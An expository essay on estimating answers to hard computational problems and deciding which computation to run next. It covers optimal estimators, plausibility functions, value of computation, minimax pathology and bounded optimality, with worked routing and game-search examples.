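An estimator needs little or no advice if a fast program can generate random instances together with their answers. It can then search for a good method by itself:

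1. List every program up to some length l.
2. Generate l⁴ instances with known answers.
3. Run each program on all of them for a fixed time, and add up its squared errors.
4. Use the program with the lowest total on the instance at hand.

This applies a standard method from statistical learning to all short programs at once. It is far from practical, since programs of up to 20 bits, less than three typed characters, already require over 300 billion runs. The total time stays polynomial only if l grows no faster than about the logarithm of n.

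Hard optimisation problems with known answers are also difficult to generate. Someone can choose a tour and then set the distances to make it the shortest, much as Horvitz and colleagues made puzzles from completed grids. But the instances she makes this way may be easier than those she has to solve.

Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose a program produces one travelling salesman instance of each size, and f is the yes-or-no answer to whether its shortest leg belongs to its shortest tour. At each size, one of two fast rules, "always answer yes" and "always answer no", has no error. An optimal estimator must do nearly as well as both rules at every large size, so its error must be almost zero. If no fast program is that accurate, the problem has no optimal estimator. With advice, the problem is trivial, because one bit for each size can store the answer.

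A logical inductor can give middling probabilities to such a sequence, because its traders profit only from patterns over many instances. Kosoy and Appel's definition compares averages separately at each size, so it gives middling probabilities only when each size has many possible instances.

### Moving an estimator to another problem

Computer scientists often solve one problem by quickly converting its instances into instances of another. An optimal estimator for the second problem doesn't always give an optimal estimator for the first. Suppose the original instances are maps with the shortest tour printed underneath, and the conversion erases the tour. An optimal estimator for the bare maps may have a large error, even though a program could read the answer off the original page without error.

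The conversion must therefore keep any information that a fast program could use. Kosoy and Appel's reductions require a fast way to sample an original instance that could have produced a given converted one. The converted instances must also have roughly the same distribution as the second problem's instances. Under these conditions, running the second problem's optimal estimator on the converted instance gives an optimal estimate for the first problem. Kosoy and Appel also show that certain natural classes contain *complete* problems, to which every problem in the class reduces in this way. An optimal estimator for one complete problem would therefore provide an optimal estimator for every problem in the class. If a problem with no optimal estimator reduces to a second problem, the second has none either.

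### MacFie's plausibility functions

MacFie (2017) reaches a similar account from a different starting point in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*. Bayesians argue that uncertainty about the physical world should follow the laws of probability, mainly by considering which bets a rational person would accept. MacFie applies the same type of argument to mathematical questions, without assuming that it must lead to the same laws.

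In his account, a *plausibility function* assigns each question in a given class a number between 0 and 1, which represents the odds at which someone would bet on yes. He includes only questions that a calculation can settle, because otherwise nobody could pay out the bets. These include all questions about the optimum of a finite instance.

If we ignore computation, the best plausibility function assigns 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one. A theory of uncertainty must therefore include a tradeoff between the quality of the answers and the computation they require. For this reason, MacFie rejects priors that no program can compute. His simplest solution is to fix a limit on resources and choose the best function within it. He writes the resulting plausibilities as p(· | S), where S is the available computing resources rather than evidence. In the rank example, changing S moves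 the plausibility of an entry from 1/2 to 0 or 1.

To compare functions, MacFie uses *proper scoring rules*, such as squared error, under which someone who thinks an event has probability y gets the best expected score by reporting y. He prefers to judge a function by its average score over a distribution of questions, and cites Kosoy's work for developing this model mathematically. The worst score would be useless for comparison, because answering 1/2 to everything would be best unless a fast program could solve the problem exactly.

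The two accounts agree on the main point, that one should judge a method by its average score within a resource limit. MacFie leaves more choices open, including the scoring rule and whether to measure computation only as n grows. Kosoy and Appel fix these choices and can therefore prove theorems.

They also agree about betting. In MacFie's market, a buyer pays P(x) for an asset that turns out to be worth f(x). If she buys S(x) units, her gain is

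$$f(x)\,S(x)-P(x)\,S(x)$$

The orthogonality condition requires this gain to be negligible on average for every fast buyer, provided that the instances come from the chosen distribution. The result can change if the buyer can look for mispriced assets. MacFie cites a 2007 result by Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma about satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true. It implies that, unless P = NP, for any fast program that sets the prices there is a fast trader who can make more than a fixed amount at infinitely many instance sizes. A dispatcher's estimates are therefore more open to exploitation when a rival picks the instances to expose her errors than when the instances come from customers.

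### The choice of distribution

Both accounts need a distribution over instances, but neither specifies which one to use. The choice matters less because an estimator that is optimal for one distribution is also nearly optimal for some others. Suppose an estimator is optimal for some distribution, and 1% of the instances have their cities in tight clusters, which a fast program can recognise. The estimator must also be nearly optimal on these instances. Otherwise, another estimator could do better overall by using a better method on them and copying the first estimator on the rest. The allowance ε is 100 times as large for the clustered instances alone, because they make up 1% of the total. Kosoy and Appel prove the same result for any reweighting of the instances that a fast program can calculate.

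The guarantee does not hold for instances that are too rare. If costs are independent, the chance that all 30 workers rank 30 jobs in the same order of cost is less than one in 10⁹⁰⁰. A factory with a cost table like this learns nothing from an estimator's average performance on random tables. The neural networks that did well on random cities but badly on an instance from a real application had a similar problem.

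Very unlikely answers cause trouble too. Suppose the question is whether a tour drawn at random is the shortest. Always answering 0 gives a mean squared error equal to the chance that it is, which shrinks faster than any power of n. So 0 is an optimal estimate for every tour, including the shortest. A logarithmic score would penalise this answer infinitely if the tour was the shortest, but Kosoy and Appel mention that it creates other difficulties and do not pursue it. Their theory is therefore of little use for p_min over complete tours, although it works for single legs.

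### One unusual instance

MacFie holds that it makes no sense to ask for the right plausibility of a single question, because the best answer is simply the truth. He discusses a claim by Kurt Gödel about the statement that there is always a nonzero digit between the n-th and n²-th digits of pi. Gödel claimed that one can estimate the probability of this statement, and that it approaches 1 as one checks more digits. The logician George Boolos wondered how far one would have to check for the probability to exceed 0.999. If the statement has a proof or a refutation, someone can build the answer into a plausibility function, so a theory for evaluating such functions cannot supply Boolos's number.

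The dispatcher likewise has to place her 30-city instance in a class before she can get a credence for it. MacFie says this choice of class, a version of the reference-class problem, is one source of subjectivity in plausibilities. He still thinks it makes sense to judge general methods, because people tend to use the same heuristics across many problems.

An estimator that is good on average may still be badly wrong about her map if the map has an unusual feature that no program could recognise in the time available. That error wouldn't count as a fault under either account. If she notices the feature, she can do better by thinking about it than by following the estimator.

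### Knowing that an estimate is optimal

Showing that an estimate is optimal is usually much harder than showing that it isn't. In the earlier invented example, the shortest leg was in the shortest tour in 80% of instances, and answering 0.8 every time has a mean squared error of 0.16. If we instead run a quick local search, and answer 0.95 when the tour it finds includes the leg and 0.35 when it doesn't, the error drops to about 0.093. This proves that 0.8 was not the best estimate, but it doesn't prove that the new answers are the best possible.

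If P = NP, a fast program can answer every question of this kind exactly. Any proof that an estimator for tours is optimal despite a substantial error would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which nobody has done. One can assume that certain problems are hard, as in the cryptographic example, but such an assumption is seldom available for a factory's own instances. The search through short programs can still be proved optimal, but the proof does not require knowing the size of its error, so it does not show whether the best possible estimate is close to 1/2 or close to the truth.

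MacFie assumes that the person choosing a plausibility function can always work out how good it is and how long it takes to run. He admits that this is false, but a theory that also represented her uncertainty about that calculation would need a further account of how well she estimates the quality of her estimates, and so on without end.

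## Deciding which computation to run next

A dispatcher with a credence for each route still has to decide whether to send the vans out now or run the computer first, and if so, what it should compute. She can use her credences to make both decisions, by estimating how much a computation would improve her choice of route. The usual measure is the *value of computation*, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed in the late 1980s. Russell sums up their method in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (2013). A program divides its deliberation into small steps and always takes the step with the highest expected value, until further computation is no longer worth the time it takes.

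### What a computation is worth

If the dispatcher stops now, she picks the candidate with the lowest expected cost. If she first runs a computation c and gets the result y, she picks the candidate with the lowest expected cost given y. The value of the computation is the average difference, less its price k(c):

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c)=\min_x E[f(x)]-E_y\Big[\min_x E[f(x)\mid y]\Big]-k(c)$$

In the earlier example, A costs 10 for certain, and B costs 8 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4. Without computing anything, she picks A and pays 10. If she works out B's cost first, she pays 8 with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks A, so she pays 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.8 on average. The computation is worth running if it costs less than the difference of 1.2, which is also B's expected improvement on A.

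The two measures differ when she can also choose C, which costs 9 with probability 0.9 and 11 with probability 0.1. C's expected improvement on A's cost of 10 is 0.9, but computing C's cost is worth only 0.1. She would choose C without computing its cost, so the result helps only if C costs 11 and she switches to A. Computing B's cost is now worth 0.72, because her alternative is C, with an expected cost of 9.2.

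Tuisov proves in *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) that the value of a computation, before she subtracts its price, is never negative, because she can always ignore the result. He also compares this value with the information gain that Entropy Search uses. The two are equal if her final task is to state probabilities that are graded with a logarithmic score. If she is rewarded only for naming the optimum, the value is the average rise in her highest p_min.

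For ordinary loss functions, information gain can be a poor guide to which computation to run next. Suppose a planner has two open questions about a schedule. The first is a toss-up, and a wrong answer means a loss of 1. She is 90% sure of the second, but a wrong answer means a loss of 100. Settling the first yields 1 bit and reduces the expected loss by 0.5, while settling the second yields 0.47 bits and reduces it by 10. Tuisov shows that ranking computations by information gain can be arbitrarily bad in this way. However, if the loss is bounded, a computation that yields very little information about everything that affects the loss can't reduce the expected loss by much.

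She can use the same formula to decide when to stop a solver. In an earlier example, she gave a credence of 1/2 to the existence of a tour shorter than 500 km, and a 0.8 chance that her solver would find one within an hour if it existed. If such a tour would save 30 and an hour's delay costs 10, the first hour is worth 0.4 × 30 − 10 = 2, so she should let the solver run. If it finds nothing, her credence drops to 1/6. Even if the solver again has a 0.8 chance of finding an existing tour, a second hour would save only 4 on average, less than the delay costs, so she should send the vans out.

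### When no single step helps

The formula assumes that she will stop after the next computation. Suppose candidate A costs 10, and candidate D's cost is the sum of two parts she hasn't worked out. Each part is 4 or 9 with equal probability, so D's expected cost is 13. Even if she works out one part and gets 4, D's expected cost is 10.5 and she would still pick A, so either computation alone is worth nothing. But with probability 1/4 both parts are 4 and D costs 8, so doing both computations saves 0.5 on average.

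Suppose computing each part subtracts k from the payoff. Under a one-step lookahead rule, the first part is not computed for any k above zero. A better plan is to compute one part and continue only if it is 4. This subtracts 1.5k on average, so it is worth starting if k is below 1/3.

To plan properly, she has to compare stopping with every possible continuation. If H is what she has computed so far, R(H) the lowest expected cost if she stops, and V(H) the lowest expected total, including the price of all further computation, then

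$$V(H)=\min\Big\{R(H),\ \min_c\big(k(c)+E_y[V(H,c,y)]\big)\Big\}$$

Tuisov notes that solving this equation is generally as hard as solving the original problem.

In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends computing, the best policy also computes, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. They also show that stopping is optimal if the rule would stop now and would also stop after any series of further results. Candidate D doesn't meet this condition, because once the first part turns out to be 4, computing the second is worth 1.

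On average, the best policy runs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost by running one. For D this limit is 0.5/k. A single run of the policy can go on much longer, however. Suppose one routing plan gets every van back on time on half of all days, and another does so on either 1/3 or 2/3 of days, with equal credence. A simulated success and a simulated failure under the second plan cancel out, so after one of each she has the same beliefs as at the start. If each simulation loses her little utility, she should go on. A rational policy can therefore sometimes lose more utility through computation than the decision is worth.

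### Simulations are not slot machines

Hay and colleagues argue that choosing which plan to simulate should not be treated as a *bandit problem*, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses which of several slot machines with unknown payouts to play. Programs for the board game Go have used bandit rules to decide which moves to explore. Each pull costs the gambler money, whereas simulating a bad plan takes no more computation than simulating a good one. A program that follows bandit rules therefore avoids options that look poor, even when another simulation might reveal that one of them is the best. The rules also have no stopping condition, because they are designed for an endless series of pulls.

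In the standard bandit problem, it is optimal to score each machine using only its own record and pull the one with the highest score. This theorem doesn't carry over to computations either, because the right choice can depend on the other options. In one example from Hay and colleagues, where higher is better, the first option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and the second 0.25 or 1.75, all with even chances. Finding out either value costs 0.2. With only these two options, it is better to examine the first. But if there is also a safe option worth 1, starting with the second raises the expected result after costs by 0.20, compared with 0.14 for starting with the first.

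As a compromise, they propose a *blinkered* policy. For each option, it plans any number of computations about that option alone, then starts on the option with the best plan. It would handle D correctly, because both missing parts concern the same candidate. This planning is manageable when each simulation ends in success or failure. If one option has a known success rate λ, every success rate for the other is equally likely, and each simulation lowers utility by k, the best policy never needs more than λ(1 − λ)/k − 3 simulations. With λ = 1/2 and k = 0.01, this is 22. But the method requires each computation to give information about only one option, which is rarely true of assignments or tours, because many candidates share each entry or leg.

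In simulations with 25 options, the blinkered policy had clearly lower losses than the other policies, where the loss combined a penalty for sampling with how far the chosen option fell short of the best one. The one-step rule stopped improving early because it soon reached a point where no single sample could change its choice. UCB1, a standard bandit rule, did worse than the blinkered policy even with a good stopping rule added. With a fixed budget of samples, UCB1 was always considerably worse than rules based on an upper bound on the value of further sampling.

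They then changed Pachi, a strong Go program, so that it used such a limit to choose among its immediate moves. It kept the bandit rule deeper in the tree, because they had nothing better to use there. On a small 9-by-9 board, the new version won 64% of 1,000 games against the original at the best of several settings, which probably overstates its advantage a little. Part of the gain came from stopping early when the best move was clear and saving the samples for later moves.

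### Why deeper search can play worse

Researchers have worked out these ideas most fully for games. I. J. Good proposed in 1968 that a chess program should choose which lines to analyse by how much analysing them would improve its move. He later used the term *Type II rationality* for making decisions in a way that accounts for the time and effort that thinking takes.

Most chess programs of the time used *minimax*. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores each position it reaches, and works backwards, assuming each player picks the move that scores best for them. It treats these estimated scores as exact. The usual defence is that searching deeper makes up for errors in the scores.

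However, deeper search can make a correct move less likely. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) describes a large class of games and scoring functions for which this happens, which is known as *pathology*. In an invented example, every position offers two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. At the search limit, 61.8% of positions are won, independently of each other, which keeps the share the same at every level. A scoring function misjudges 10% of positions at random.

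| How the program judges a position | Share misjudged |
|---|---|
| Scores the position itself | 10.0% |
| Minimax, one move ahead | 11.7% |
| Minimax, two moves ahead | 14.1% |
| Minimax, three moves ahead | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule, using its own score and the scores one move ahead | 8.7% |

A commenter under *Applications of logical uncertainty* argues that pathology must come from a failure to update correctly on the evidence. The example supports this, and the mistake there is throwing away the first score. Given only the two scores from one move ahead, even Bayes' rule misjudges 11.7% of positions, because it gives the same verdicts as minimax. Someone who keeps all the earlier evidence and has the right probabilities can't expect to do worse by looking further, since she could always ignore what she finds. There is no such guarantee if her probabilities are wrong.

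Real games differ from the example because a good position usually leads to other good positions. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) cites a study by Dana Nau and colleagues that found pathology strongest when players have many moves to choose from, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the scoring function takes few distinct values. Pathology was not widespread in real games, though it could occur in some chess sub-games and some versions of the board game Kalah. Deeper search normally helps in chess-like games, and *Research Re* (2024) mentions several studies in which it was associated with stronger play.

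Abramson's program also stopped showing pathology once the scoring function could recognise wins at various depths, not just at the bottom of the tree. Another way to avoid pathology is the *product rule*, which treats the scores as independent chances of winning and multiplies them. According to *Predicting The Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree* (2013), in earlier experiments this rule avoided pathology in a class of artificial games, and it did better than minimax on average in the versions of Kalah tested.

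### Scores as evidence

Hansson and Mayer (2013) treat every score as Bayesian evidence in *Heuristic Search as Evidential Reasoning*, first presented in 1989. Their program learns from solved problems how likely each true distance to the goal is for a given score. It also uses the fact that neighbouring positions must be at similar distances from the goal. If one point is 17 feet from the goal, a second point one foot away from it must be between 16 and 18 feet from the goal. If the second point is also one foot from a third that is 19 feet from the goal, its own distance must be 18 feet.

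Write Oᵢ for the true distance from position i and hᵢ for its score. The belief about Oᵢ is then proportional to

$$P(O_i\mid \text{evidence elsewhere})\;P(h_i\mid O_i)\prod_{j}P(\text{evidence below } j\mid O_i)$$

where j runs over the positions one move further on. Positions pass these factors to one another as messages, much as in belief propagation for assignments. The scores of positions partway down the tree, which minimax ignores, count as well.

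Hansson and Mayer tested the program on the Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3-by-3 frame. They measured how often a program's chosen move led towards the goal. Their program passed 70% after looking fewer than seven moves ahead, which meant examining about 175 positions. A standard method that treats the scores as accurate had to look 25 moves ahead and examine about six million positions. The comparison is less clear than it sounds, because most moves made far from the goal lead towards it. For starting positions at least 25 moves away, random moves did so nearly 69% of the time, so the standard method was barely better than chance even when it looked 25 moves ahead.

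The program had also learned from the solutions to every possible puzzle, which nobody would have for a hard problem. When it learned instead from 1,000 random puzzles and the 500 positions nearest the goal, it needed about 750 positions to reach 70%, still far fewer than six million.

### Passing distributions up the tree

Hansson and Mayer's program evaluates a tree but does not choose which parts to grow. Frank explains in *Rational partial state-graph search* that Russell and Wefald's program MGSS* chose positions to expand by their value of computation, but then used ordinary minimax to pick the move. It played much better than a standard program that examined the same number of positions, though not necessarily better than one given the same time. It also planned only one expansion ahead, so it stopped as soon as no single expansion could change its move.

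Eric Baum and Warren Smith combined the two approaches. Their program gives each leaf position in the search tree a probability distribution over the value that further search would assign to it. Suppose one move leads, after a forced reply, to a position with two continuations. Each is independently worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the player will learn which before choosing between them. Another move leads to a certain 6. The first move has an expected value of 7.5, because the player gets 0 only if both continuations are worth 0, which has probability 1/4. Minimax uses only the average value of each continuation, so it values the first move at 5 and chooses the second.

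In general, if the values are independent, the distribution of the best of them is a product:

$$P(\max_i V_i\le z)=\prod_i P(V_i\le z)$$

Their program stores each distribution as a finite set of values with probabilities, so it can pass these products up the tree exactly. It then expands the positions whose results would most change the estimated value of searching further. This avoids the one-step rule's mistake with D, because it counts a result as useful if it helps decide whether to continue searching.

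Baum and Smith (1997), in *A Bayesian Approach to Relevance in Game Playing*, made some bold simplifications. One was to assume that the worth of expanding several positions is the sum of their separate worths, which they proved can't be exactly right. They tested their method on several games, including Othello and Kalah, and found that the values were far from independent. Even so, their way of evaluating a tree played significantly better than both minimax and the product rule on the same trees. Their full program beat a highly ranked, comparable Othello program of the standard kind, even when the opponent had considerably more time.

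### The cost of choosing

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. If the dispatcher's computer takes an hour to decide whether another hour of solving is worthwhile, she has lost an hour that could have been spent solving. She could first check whether that calculation is worth doing, but the check also takes computation, so she would have to ask whether the check is worth doing, and so on without end.

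One reply is to use rules that take so little computation that nobody needs to deliberate about them. Baum and Smith, for example, expand a fixed fraction of the positions at the edge of the tree before recalculating anything, which keeps the computation spent on choosing proportional to the size of the tree.

Sometimes a program can choose its next computation without calculating the values. Tuisov considers a program that extends partial routes, where g is a route's cost so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. Suppose the best total cost through each partial route is g + wh plus an error, where w is a weight and the error has the same distribution for every route. Suppose also that extending a route reveals this total. Then extending the route with the lowest g + wh offers the largest expected improvement on the best solution found so far. Computing g + wh takes only one multiplication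 and one addition per route. A*, a standard route-finding method, uses this order with w = 1, and a common variant uses larger values of w. In practice a single extension rarely reveals the total, so the rule only approximates the value of computation.

A randomised solver can also be restarted on a fixed schedule that requires no beliefs. Kautz and colleagues describe one with time limits in the proportions 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on. Its expected running time is within a logarithmic factor of that of the best fixed limit, whatever the distribution of running times. But they point out that this factor can exceed 100 in practice, so someone who knows something about the solver could do much better.

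A second reply is to learn a policy in advance. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) treats the optimal choice of computations as intractable and trains a program to approximate it. The method uses the fact that the value of the information from a computation lies between its one-step value and the value of perfect information. For D's first part, these limits are 0 and 0.5. Training takes time, but every later decision can use the resulting policy. The policy may still do badly on instances unlike those in its training.

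The third reply is to judge a whole program by its results. In 1995 Russell and Devika Subramanian called a program *bounded optimal* if no other program for the same machine does better on average in the same environment. Such a program may calculate the value of some computations and not others, and neither choice needs a separate justification. In the solver example, sending the vans out at once gains nothing, always running the solver for one hour gains 2 on average, and allowing a second hour if the first fails loses 1.6. If calculating the value afresh each morning lowered the gain by 3, the dispatcher would do better to skip that calculation and run the solver for an hour every day.

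Finding a good program also takes computation. The regress now faces the program's designer instead of the dispatcher each morning, and the designer can spread that computation over many instances. But this doesn't give the designer a way to prove that the search has gone on long enough.
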